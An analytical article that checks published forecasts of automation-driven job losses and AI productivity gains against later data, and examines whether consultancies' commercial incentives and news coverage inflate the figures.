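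The forecast job losses are harder to check because they are also measured against a world without more robots. According to Daily Maverick, Oxford Economics expected the manufacturing workforce to be 8.5% smaller in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. That implies about 235 million factory workers without the additional robots and 215 million with them.

But Oxford Economics also estimated how many workers each robot displaced, so it is possible to calculate the job losses implied by the smaller number of robots. RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019) reports Oxford Economics' estimate that each robot had displaced about 1.6 factory workers, with 1.3 in richer areas and 2.2 in poorer ones. The table applies these ratios, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's, to an increase from 2.25 million to 8.8 million robots.

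| Workers displaced per robot | Factory jobs lost by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (richer areas) | 9 million |
| 1.6 (average) | 10 million |
| 2.2 (poorer areas) | 14 million |
| 3.3 (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | 22 million |

At Oxford Economics' own average number of jobs lost per robot, robots would displace about half as many workers as the firm forecast. The ratio for poorer areas may be more appropriate because most new robots are going to China, but even that gives only 14 million workers. The last row exceeds 20 million, but it applies a US estimate to the whole world, and that estimate includes jobs lost outside factories.

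## Forecasts of productivity and economic growth

If machines take over work that people now do, the same workforce can produce more. Consultancies and banks have estimated the resulting gain at $2.6 trillion to $33 trillion a year. Where anyone has compared these forecasts with results, the gains have mostly arrived late or been much smaller than predicted. American productivity has grown faster since 2019, but economists so far attribute little of the improvement to AI.

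### Adding up uses or modelling the economy

Forecasters reach these totals in two ways. Some list the possible uses of a technology, estimate how much companies spend on the work each use would affect, multiply by an assumed saving, and add up the results. If companies spend $400 billion a year on answering customers' questions and AI could cut that by 30%, this use is worth $120 billion a year. MGI did this for 63 uses of generative AI in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) and estimated a total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

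This method lets a manager check a single line of the estimate against experience. But it usually assumes that every company that could use the technology does so, and it leaves out what happens to workers who are displaced. The estimated total is the same whether customer service staff who lose their jobs find equally productive work or none at all.

Other forecasters assume a productivity gain for each industry and feed it into a model of the whole economy. In such a model, cheaper production lowers prices, people spend what they save, and workers move to growing industries. The result is a change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale or provides through its government. PwC used a model of this kind for *Sizing the prize* (2017), which forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2030. The model makes the forecast consistent,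 but most of the result depends on the assumed productivity gain, which the model doesn't test.

### Why value is not GDP

The first method estimates "value", which newspapers often report as if it were GDP. Suppose tax advisers buy AI software for $10 million a year, which lets them do the same work with $30 million less labour. Competition forces them to pass the remaining $20 million to their clients through lower fees. The clients also spend fewer evenings looking for receipts, and they would have paid $15 million for that free time.

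| Benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advisers' saving on labour | $30 million |
| Software maker's revenue | $10 million |
| Clients' saving on fees | $20 million |
| Clients' free evenings | $15 million |
| Total "value" | $75 million |

The advisers' $30 million appears twice because it pays for both the software and the lower fees. The free evenings are a benefit, but GDP doesn't include them because nobody sells them. The country gains $30 million worth of labour and uses $10 million worth of resources to make the software. GDP therefore rises by $20 million if the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, and hardly at all if they don't.

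In 2013, the McKinsey Global Institute forecast that consumers would receive much of the value from twelve technologies, and in many cases "a significant majority". This forecast could be correct even if GDP barely changed. Official statistics are little help in checking it because the US national accounts have no line for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, has tried to estimate AI's effect indirectly. The main model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity, but the evidence is weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

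### McKinsey's review of its big data forecast

In 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute published an influential report on "big data", the analysis of very large collections of records, that estimated its potential value in five areas. In December 2016, the institute's *The age of analytics* estimated how much of that value organisations had captured.

| Area | Share of the estimated value captured by 2016 |
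|---|---|
| Location-based services | 50–60% |
| US retail | 30–40% |
| Manufacturing | 20–30% |
| EU public sector | 10–20% |
| US health care | 10–20% |

The midpoints average 29%. If the 2011 figures had been forecasts for 2016, a forecast of "no change" would have been closer in four of the five areas. MGI nevertheless concluded that the potential "has not been oversold". It argued that the potential was larger than it had first thought because the technology had improved and new uses had appeared since 2011.

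The conclusion is defensible only because an estimate of potential has no deadline, so no result could have contradicted it. A hospital that bought software in 2011 because of the estimate would still have been disappointed. The shares are also MGI's own judgements, since no statistical office measures the value of big data.

Michael Chui, who co-wrote the review, explained the shortfall by saying that many analytics projects had produced valuable insights but companies had struggled to change how they worked in response, according to Computer Weekly's *McKinsey finds hard work to do in Big Data Revisited report* (2017). He gave the example of software that predicts when a machine will break down, which a repair department has little reason to use if its staff are paid for heroic repairs. In location services and retail, the two areas that had made the most progress, companies faced competitors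 that had been built around data from the start.

A forecast based on uses leaves out most of this, including the repair department, because it only multiplies spending by an estimated saving.

### Forecasts for 2022 and 2025

MGI has also revised a forecast for the "Internet of Things", meaning machines and household objects that sensors connect to the internet. In 2015 it put the potential value at $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. Consultancy.uk's *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025) reports that McKinsey later found that $1.6 trillion had been captured in 2020, and cut its range for 2025 to $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion. From 2020, the value would have had to grow by about 20% a year to reach the bottom of the original range and 47% a year to reach the top. McKinsey has not published a figure for the value captured in 2025.

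Gartner (2018) forecast that the "business value" of AI would rise from $692 billion in 2017 to $3.9 trillion in 2022, counting lower costs, new revenue and better customer experience. Nobody measures this total, and one company's new revenue may be another's lost sales. But $3.9 trillion was nearly 4% of world GDP in 2022, which is very hard to reconcile with how few companies used AI. In September 2023, fewer than 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau they were using it to produce goods or services. Large companies used it more, but they would have needed enormous gains to make up the difference.

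Gartner also misjudged how growth would change over time. It expected growth to slow to 17% in 2022 and stay low for several years as the technology matured. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, spending on AI and use of it rose much faster than before.

*Disruptive technologies*, a 2013 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, forecast that twelve technologies could be worth $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year by 2025. Automating knowledge work, such as answering customers or analysing documents, accounted for $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion of this, and advanced robotics for $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion.

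MGI's 2013 forecast for knowledge work correctly anticipated that software would handle ordinary language well by 2025, which few people expected at the time. MGI itself was much more cautious in 2017, when it dated human-level language ability to the 2040s. But it had also estimated in 2013 that by 2025 the software would do as much work as 110 million to 140 million full-time employees, and adoption has not come close. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in mid-2026 that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

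The robotics figure also looks too high. Nearly half of its lower end came from health care, including robotic surgery and artificial limbs. Excluding that leaves about $0.9 trillion, or $180,000 a year for each of the 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Oxford Economics estimated that a robot displaces about 1.6 factory workers, so each of those workers would have to cost more than $110,000 a year. Most new robots are in China, where factory workers earn a small fraction of that. MGI also counted cleaning robots and other service machines, which would lower the figure per robot, but probably not by enough to make the estimate plausible.

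### From trillions to growth rates

Forecasts such as "$15.7 trillion by 2030" and "7% of GDP over ten years" are easier to compare when converted to percentage points of yearly growth. If a technology makes output a fraction x higher after n years than it would otherwise have been, it adds (1 + x)^(1/n) − 1 to growth each year. PwC's $15.7 trillion would make world GDP 14% higher in 2030, which is 1.0 percentage point a year over the 13 years from 2017.

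Accenture's *Why Artificial Intelligence is the Future of Growth* (2016) treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. It forecast that AI could double growth rates in twelve rich countries by 2035, with American growth at 4.6% instead of 2.6%. MGI's *Modeling the impact of AI on the world economy* (2018) forecast that AI would add $13 trillion, or about 16%, to world output by 2030. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. MGI's 2025 report on agents and robots estimated that these could be worth $2.9 trillion a year to the United States by 2030.

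| Forecast | Where | Increase in output | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGI, 2013 (twelve technologies) | World | 18–43% | 12 years | 1.4–3.0 |
| Accenture, 2016 | US | – | rate in 2035 | 2.0 |
| PwC, 2017 | World | 14% | 13 years | 1.0 |
| Gartner, 2018 | World | 3% | 5 years | 0.6 |
| MGI, 2018 | World | 16% | 12 years | 1.2 |
| MGI, 2023 (generative AI) | World | 2.6–4.4% | 10 years (assumed) | 0.3–0.4 |
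| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 |
| MGI, 2025 | US | 9.5% | 5 years | 1.8 |

The first, fourth, sixth and last rows convert value as if all of it were GDP, so they overstate the growth these forecasters expected. For generative AI, MGI gave its own range of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year until 2040, depending on how quickly companies adopt the technology and what workers do with the time it saves.

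The forecasts look much less alarming as growth rates than as trillions of dollars. American productivity growth roughly doubled between 1995 and the mid-2000s, from about 1.5% a year to 3%, as companies adopted computers and the internet. PwC and MGI forecast a smaller increase than that, though for the whole world and over a longer period. A headline figure of $4.4 trillion a year amounts to less than half a percentage point of growth.

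MGI's 2013 forecast is the exception. At market exchange rates, the world economy grew by a little under 3% a year between 2013 and 2025. If the top of MGI's range had been extra GDP, twelve technologies would have produced all of that growth, and rising population, better schooling and all other inventions would have contributed nothing.

### What American productivity did

The United States is the best place to look for an effect of AI on productivity, because its companies adopted AI early and its productivity data are reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these growth rates for labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in businesses outside farming.

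| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.7 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle, which is about the increase Goldman Sachs forecast AI would produce worldwide. However, the timing of the pickup doesn't match the spread of AI. Carollo and colleagues conclude that it mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small. Growth was fastest in 2024 and slowed in 2025, even as more companies adopted AI.

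*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) groups American industries by how much AI could help with their work. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But it was already growing faster there before generative AI, and the trends have not changed much since.

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is somewhat more positive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees the beginnings of a productivity gain from AI, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". In July he had told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year (冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). PwC's forecast, if the gains are spread evenly over time,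 implies about 7% over the same period, fourteen times as much.

AI has also affected GDP through spending on data centres, which these forecasts did not cover. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on American data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom in this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because most of the equipment is imported. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. He warns that these results come from a single model. Building a data centre adds to demand even if the computers inside turn out to be useless, so this gain doesn't show that forecasts of higher worker productivity were right.

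### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Furman's half a point is close to an earlier forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years, and GDP by about 1%.

The calculation has only a few steps, so it is easy to see where it differs from the others:

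1. AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, measured by its cost.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. This leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. In early experiments, AI cut the labour needed for a task by 27% on average. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of such tasks, so total costs fall by about 15.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%.

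Acemoglu lowered the estimate to about 0.55% because the experiments had tested easy tasks with clear right answers, and he expected smaller savings on harder tasks.

Goldman Sachs' economists estimated in 2024 that AI would automate 25% of work tasks and raise American productivity by about 9% over ten years. This implies a saving of about 36% on each automated task. The table shows the results of putting their assumptions into Acemoglu's formula, first one at a time and then together.

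| Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 15.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 36% (Goldman Sachs) | 1.7% |
| 25% (Goldman Sachs) | 15.4% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 36% | 9.0% |

The estimates differ more in the share of work affected (a factor of 5.4) than in the saving (a factor of 2.3). Acemoglu's share is small mainly because of the 23% in the second step. Without that step, AI would affect 20% of work, and the gain would be 3.1% even with his cautious estimate of the saving. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of what AI can do will be worth paying for by the early 2030s than about what it can do.

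The 23% figure now looks too low. It came from a study of computer vision, where a company typically had to pay for a system trained for its own purposes. A bakery, for example, might want a camera to inspect ingredients. By contrast, a company can use a general language model by subscribing to it. Soto and colleagues report that the cost of the chips that run these models has also fallen steeply. The 27% saving looks outdated too, because it came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers. AI agents now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

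But even with falling prices, the Goldman Sachs estimate has a weakness, because a saving on one task may not raise the company's output. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10% improvement in a task may not bring the firm a proportional gain if the delay is in another task. If programmers write code twice as fast but the testing team doesn't speed up, the company releases no more software than before. It saves money only if it moves some of the programmers to testing or employs fewer of them.

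Executives also seem to overestimate the gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Forecasts that add up cost savings may therefore overstate those savings and leave out the main sources of gains.

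So far, Acemoglu's forecast has matched the data better than any of the consultancies' forecasts. This is only mild evidence for it, because a technology that transforms the economy in the 2030s could easily have had the same small effect by 2026.

### The case for a delay

Economists have good reasons to expect a delay before a new technology raises productivity. Companies that adopt one have to retrain staff, reorganise departments and try things that fail. This takes working hours, but statisticians record little of it as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the "productivity J-curve".

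Productivity statistics can understate the gains from AI at first and exaggerate them later. A hypothetical company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company is building something valuable. Two years later the ten return to their old jobs and the company produces $11.5 million. Statisticians would record a 28% rise from the low point, but the real improvement on the original level is 15%.

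Electricity is the usual historical example of a technology that took decades to produce large productivity gains. Nineteenth-century factories had one large engine, which drove all the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, drew on the economic historian Paul David to explain why replacing the engine with an electric motor achieved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Most did not do so until after the First World War, more than thirty years after the first power stations opened.

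Furman thinks many American companies are now on the downward part of the curve. In his July comments, he divided companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far, most have not really started, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and become much more productive. He expects the first two groups to follow the third, and productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%. He rejects the view of some people in Silicon Valley that it could reach 10%.

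Federal Reserve and Brookings economists reached a similar view in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025). They thought generative AI would most likely make a "noteworthy contribution" to the level of productivity, within a wide range of outcomes (Fortune, 2025). Predicting a higher level is a weaker claim than predicting permanently faster growth, because growth returns to its old rate once companies have finished adopting the technology. The economists asked whether generative AI would resemble the light bulb, which improved productivity once, the dynamo, which led to further inventions for decades, or the microscope, which made research more productive.

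Others believe the upturn has already come. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a claim that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the curve. The revised figure for 2025 is 2.3%, about one and a half times the average for 2007 to 2019 but lower than the figure for 2024. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, took the opposite view in the Yicai article. He calculated that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which then fell in 2026. But he spoke in July, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1% and reported 3.6% for the third. These estimates change too much within a few months to show either a boom or a slump.

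The argument that productivity gains take time to appear is sound, but it can excuse almost any forecast. Goldman Sachs's forecast allows for a long delay because its ten-year period begins only once companies have widely adopted the technology. MGI allowed for some delay in 2018, when it expected AI to contribute at least three times as much to growth by 2030 as in the first five years. But both PwC and MGI gave totals for 2030, so gains that arrived in 2040 would not make their forecasts correct.

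PwC forecast that AI would raise North American output by 14.5% by 2030, close to its figure for the world. Even on optimistic assumptions, the gain would now be about a third of that. If Furman is right about both the half a point so far and the acceleration to come, and AI supplies all of the extra percentage point each year from now on, American output would be nearly 5% higher by the end of 2030 because of AI. To reach PwC's figure, AI would have to add more than three points a year, and productivity would have to grow at about twice its average rate since 1947.

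## Whether commercial incentives bias the numbers

Many of the firms that forecast large gains from AI also sell advice on how to achieve them, and critics often conclude that the firms inflate their numbers to win business. There is some evidence for this in forecasts of economic gains, but very little in forecasts of job losses. The highest well-known estimate of job losses came from academics with nothing to sell.

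### Who pays

McKinsey's partners, not its clients, fund the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), so no client can order a result. But the institute is not separate from the business. The partners earn their living by advising companies on the subjects it researches. According to MGI, three of McKinsey's senior partners led the institute in 2017, and its project teams included consultants from the firm's offices.

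Accenture gives the clearest view of how much money is involved because it is a listed company. In the year to August 2025, its revenue from generative AI tripled to $2.7 billion, about 4% of its total of $69.7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Accenture*. S&P Global (2025) reported that new orders for this work had grown from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion. Few companies in the industry report AI earnings separately, according to Outlook Business' *Accenture's FY25 Revenue Up 7% YoY, AI Deal Bookings Double*. McKinsey, BCG, PwC and Deloitte are not required to, as they have no public shareholders. Even Accenture's AI revenue is becoming harder to isolate. Its total revenue for 2026 was $74.2 billion, and in October its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that AI was "now embedded across all of our work" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*).

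Analyst firms earn money from research subscriptions and conference tickets. According to Pollock and Williams in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Gartner leads a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms. Industry associations can pay for a study, as the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) did when it hired Metra Martech.

### How an honest firm can publish a biased number

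A consultancy can mislead readers through its choice of topic, even if all its figures are accurate. A firm that sells automation projects will study automation more often than ageing or trade, and readers who see hundreds of forecasts about one cause of job loss may overestimate its importance.

Source Global Research's *The Impact of Cognitive Technologies on Our Working Lives* reviewed what consultancies had published on this subject between early 2015 and June 2016. It praised work by Deloitte and Accenture but found that few firms had done their own research. Those that cited any usually repeated Gartner's "one in three jobs" or Oxford's 47%. It also judged most reports on automating office processes to be fairly obviously meant to promote services for cutting back-office costs. Source sells consultancies advice on improving their publications, so it has its own reason to find fault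 with them.

Assumptions leave more room for bias. In October 2026 McKinsey estimated that cost-effective use of AI in selected tasks could be worth $2.52 trillion a year. When it assumed that AI would cost 30% more, the estimate fell by 34% to $1.67 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). Nobody knows the future cost of AI to within 30%, so a firm that wanted a higher estimate could assume a lower cost and defend the choice. To its credit, McKinsey published the comparison, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

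The firm then chooses which result to put first. MGI's 2017 summary emphasized the 75 million to 375 million workers who would need to switch occupational categories, and left its slowest scenario, in which fewer than 10 million would switch, to a table.

Finally, a firm can choose not to publish a dull result. Suppose five teams honestly estimate the share of work that AI will take over at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, and the right answer is 10%. If the firm publishes only the two highest estimates, readers see an average of 14.5%. Outsiders cannot measure this kind of bias because they never see the other three estimates.

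An annual survey is harder to withhold, since readers would notice a missing year. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 80% of respondents who used AI said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed to their company's profit, the same share as a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (2026). McKinsey published this disappointing result and called the gap between individual and company gains "striking" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*). But McKinsey also sells help with closing that gap, so a survey showing that AI had already raised profits everywhere would have been worse for its business.

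### Why forecasters gain by standing out

Economists have studied the incentives of people who forecast growth and inflation. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modeled forecasters who all have the same information and beliefs. In their model, regular customers track forecasters' accuracy closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time.

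The second group of customers is enough to make forecasters publish different forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that growth next year has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being zero. Those whose forecasts prove right share the publicity equally.

- If all 100 forecast 2%, each has a 60% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity.
- A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of getting all of it, so others follow.
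- The switching stops when 60 forecast 2%, 30 forecast 3% and 10 forecast zero. Each forecaster can then expect 1% of the publicity and would get less by moving.

In the model, published forecasts differ even though all the forecasters believe the same thing. The model also predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest from the average. Laster and colleagues found support for this prediction in twenty years of forecasts of American growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters kept departing from it by a wide margin.

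Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that the effect of incentives depends on what forecasters compete for. Suppose most people expect machines to take over 10% of work, and a forecaster's own research, which is about as reliable as the common view, points to 30%. An honest forecast would weight the two equally and come out at 20%. In a contest with one winner, the forecaster does better with a number between 20% and 30%, where fewer rivals would share the prize.

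If customers take forecasts at face value, a forecaster who mainly wants a reputation for being well informed has the opposite temptation, to move the number towards the common view, because a forecast far from the outcome looks like poor research. Once customers learn to expect this, the forecasts are less precise but not biased in either direction.

In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) tested whether forecasters' motive to stand out is stronger than their motive to blend in, using a quarterly survey of about 40 professional forecasters in the United States. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too little weight to information that everybody has, such as the average forecast from the previous survey, and one who wants to blend in should give it too much. The forecasters gave it too little. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years and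 so bring no publicity, showed no such bias.

This is good evidence that competition for attention distorts forecasts, but it applies only partly to consultancies. Ottaviani and Sørensen assumed that customers eventually learn the outcome, which they never will for an estimate of technical potential. They also left out forecasters they call "partisan", who gain from the decisions people base on a forecast. A consultancy that sells automation projects is partisan in this sense.

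The desire to stand out also spreads forecasts further apart without necessarily raising them. It could still raise the numbers that reach the public. If most people expect 10% of jobs to disappear, a forecaster who wants to differ has much more room above that figure than below it, and a newspaper is more likely to report a forecast of 47% than one of 9%.

### What a wrong prediction costs Gartner

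Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, have watched analyst firms at work for more than two decades. For *The business of expectations* (2010), one of them spent almost a year with an English council that was choosing software. The council asked Gartner about its favourite supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. A colleague of theirs later met the supplier and was impressed, but the council dropped it anyway.

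Gartner takes care over judgements of this kind because they create winners and losers who complain. One analyst told the researchers that everything Gartner published had at least two peer reviews, and that as many as 17 people might review something controversial.

Gartner's broader predictions seem to get much less scrutiny. At a conference in about 2006, a Gartner analyst showed his old slides to more than 200 people and asked them to vote on whether he had been right. In one slide from 1996, he had predicted that distance learning would be "a mainstream activity on 80% of the campuses" by 2001. Few hands went up. He then asked who offered partly online courses, got a few more hands, and moved on to the next slide. Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose". They attract interest for a while, nobody defends them for long, and their failure appears to do the firm little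 harm.

Gartner left its 2014 "one in three jobs" forecast out of its own press release. No supplier loses a sale if Gartner is wrong about the number of jobs in 2025, so nobody has much reason to demand a correction.

Analyst firms also make money by deflating other people's claims. *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) describes hype as a business in its own right, in which analysts both promote and challenge claims. Analysts question suppliers in private briefings, and one told the researchers that some of what suppliers said amounted to "lies". But the same firms sell guides to the next big technology. Gartner's best-known chart, the hype cycle, began in 1995 as a warning to buyers not to rush in, but according to the chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, it became a guide to when to buy over time.

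In 2018 HfS Research, a rival analyst firm, mocked Gartner on its blog, Horses for Sources, for switching its forecast from one in three jobs lost to a net gain in jobs starting in 2020. It complained that Gartner used "automation" and "AI" interchangeably and gave no example of how the new jobs would arise. One Gartner analyst had even supported the forecast of a net gain by describing how retailers would cut labour costs. HfS also argued that technology suppliers love hype because it persuades their clients to invest.

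HfS had its own product to promote, since the same post advertised a study it had conducted with the consultancy KPMG. More than half of the companies surveyed expected automation to affect routine office roles significantly within two years. HfS's criticism of Gartner's reasoning still holds up. Money is a less convincing explanation for Gartner's reversal, because Gartner sold the same kind of research to the same kind of customer in 2014 and in 2017, so its incentive stayed the same while its forecast changed direction.

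### Whether the forecasts lean the way the money does

If incentives bias the numbers, companies that sell different things should err in different directions. Robot makers should forecast job gains, because fear of job losses makes robots harder to sell. The IFR's studies did forecast gains, using a method that never subtracted the jobs lost to robots, and they are the clearest case of forecasts that suited their funder.

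If commercial incentives bias forecasts, firms that sell transformation projects should predict large changes in either direction, because clients who expect little change need little help. MGI, PwC and BCG all did, but this is weak evidence of bias because almost every famous forecast is of large changes, including those from universities. Gartner was an exception in 2017, when it forecast a net gain of half a million jobs worldwide, which is hardly any change.

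It is more informative to compare forecasts of the same thing by people with and without something to sell.

| Question | Forecast by a seller | Forecast by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs at high risk | 38% (PwC) | 47% (Frey and Osborne), 9% (Arntz and colleagues) |
| Effect of digital technology on German jobs by 2025 | +350,000 (BCG) | −10,000 or −6,000 (Mönnig and Wolter) |
| AI's addition to output | 14.5% by 2030, North America (PwC) | about 1% over ten years, US (Acemoglu) |
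| Effect of robots on jobs | Gain of 1.9–3.5 million, 2012–20 (IFR) | None overall (London School of Economics) |

In the first row, which is about possible losses, PwC's figure lies between two academic estimates. In each of the other three, which are about gains, the seller is more optimistic. The comparisons are rough, because the forecasts differ in scope and timing, and four pairs of well-known forecasts are not a proper sample. But the consultancies' forecasts of AI's effect on growth cluster at the high end, mostly at one percentage point a year or more.

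Some of the consultancies' errors went against their interests. In 2017 MGI predicted that machines would master language much later than they did, which would not have helped to sell language software, and BCG forecast too few factory robots. Forrester warns that most companies planning to replace staff with AI are not ready to do so. Automation also threatens the consultancies' own business, because software that can write code and prepare accounts could replace work they now charge for. Accenture's Sweet still has to assure investors that AI is a "tailwind".

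Defenders of the firms can also point out that McKinsey and the World Economic Forum have published comparisons in which earlier expectations turned out too high. This is to their credit, but in both cases the expectations came from executives who answered surveys. It is harder for firms to publish their own mistakes, and MGI's review of its big data estimate, for example, did not concede that the estimate had been too high.

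Analyst firms seldom revisit their job forecasts. Forrester is an exception, having admitted that it was wrong about business-to-business salespeople. Gartner appears never to have published a comparison of its 2014 or 2017 job forecasts with what happened.

### Bias, honest error and methods that exaggerate

A forecast may be too high because of a commercial incentive, an honest mistake or a method that produces high numbers no matter who uses it. It is hard to tell which by looking at the errors.

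One reason is that a forecaster may have sensible grounds for leaning one way. Suppose a consultancy thinks that underestimating a disruption would cost its clients three times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The best single number to give them is then one that it expects to be too high three times out of four. That number would look biased, although the firm had reported what served its clients. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish a forecaster who reasons badly from one who considers some errors worse than others. The tests also cannot reveal whether the forecaster had the client's costs or the firm's in mind.

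There is good evidence that people overestimate the speed of automation even when they have no sales motive. The executives in the World Economic Forum's surveys were mostly buyers of the technology, and their forecasts of how much work machines would do were at least as wrong as the consultancies'. Similarly, *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that economic forecasters who do not call themselves professionals show the same error patterns as those who do. Competition for customers is therefore less likely to explain all of the distortion that Gemmi and Valchev found.

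A method can produce exaggerated numbers regardless of who uses it. For example, adding up the value of every possible use of AI gives a large total. The choice of model also explains why PwC estimated that 38% of American jobs were at high risk, while Arntz and colleagues estimated only 9%. But PwC chose its model after seeing a result it found surprisingly low.

Commercial incentives could bias a forecast most through the choice of model, which is also the step outsiders can see least. A firm may try several reasonable models and in good faith prefer the one whose answer seems most plausible, and people who sell business transformation may find large numbers plausible. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their methods before they collect data. A consultancy could do the same, or publish the result of every model it tried.

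## How the figures are used in news, policy and company strategy

Most people learn about automation forecasts from news stories, speeches or government documents, not from the original reports. The writers of these shorten the forecasts and often leave out the scenario or conditions attached to the figures. Governments have quoted the figures freely, but the figures seem to have had little influence on their decisions. It is harder to tell how much companies act on them.

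### How a scenario became a prediction

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) projected that automation could displace 800 million jobs by 2030 only in the fastest of its 2017 scenarios. News stories followed within weeks. *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs in the Next 13 Years* (Meyer, 2017) covered the report for Fortune, and *The robots are coming* (Gray, 2017) covered it for the World Economic Forum's website. The trade site Robotics 24/7 ran a shorter story, *Robotic Automation to Supplant 800 Million Jobs Worldwide by 2030* (2017), as did Public Radio of Armenia, whose *Robots to take 800 million jobs by 2030* relayed a BBC report.

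| Where | Number | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey Global Institute, scenario table | 10, 400 or 800 million | "potentially displaced" |
| Meyer, headline | as many as 800 million | may |
| Meyer, first sentence | 400–800 million | will |
| Gray, first sentence | 800 million | might |
| Robotics 24/7, headline | 800 million | no qualifier |
| Robotics 24/7, first sentence | as many as 800 million | may |
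| Public Radio of Armenia, first sentence | up to 800 million | will |

None of the four stories opens with the slowest scenario. Meyer presented MGI's midpoint of 400 million as a minimum, as MGI had done in part of its summary. His story quotes Susan Lund, a co-author of the report, only in its last line, where she expects enough jobs for everyone "in most scenarios".

The Armenian story takes its 800 million figure from the fastest scenario but its figure for India, 9% of jobs, from the midpoint. A reader would conclude that India had little to fear even in the fastest scenario, which MGI never claimed.

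The range also appeared in academic writing. Wolters wrote in 2020 that estimates of the number of jobs at risk ran from 10 million to 800 million across different studies. MGI's scenarios alone cover that range, so one firm's uncertainty can look like disagreement between researchers.

Forecasters also headline the highest figures from their own work. BCG's publication on Britain's "£1 trillion AI opportunity" takes its title from the top of three scenarios, which its methodology note puts at between £400 billion and £1 trillion. The £1 trillion is a ten-year total. In that scenario AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, so the gain in the tenth year alone would be about 8% of GDP, or roughly £240 billion at today's prices.

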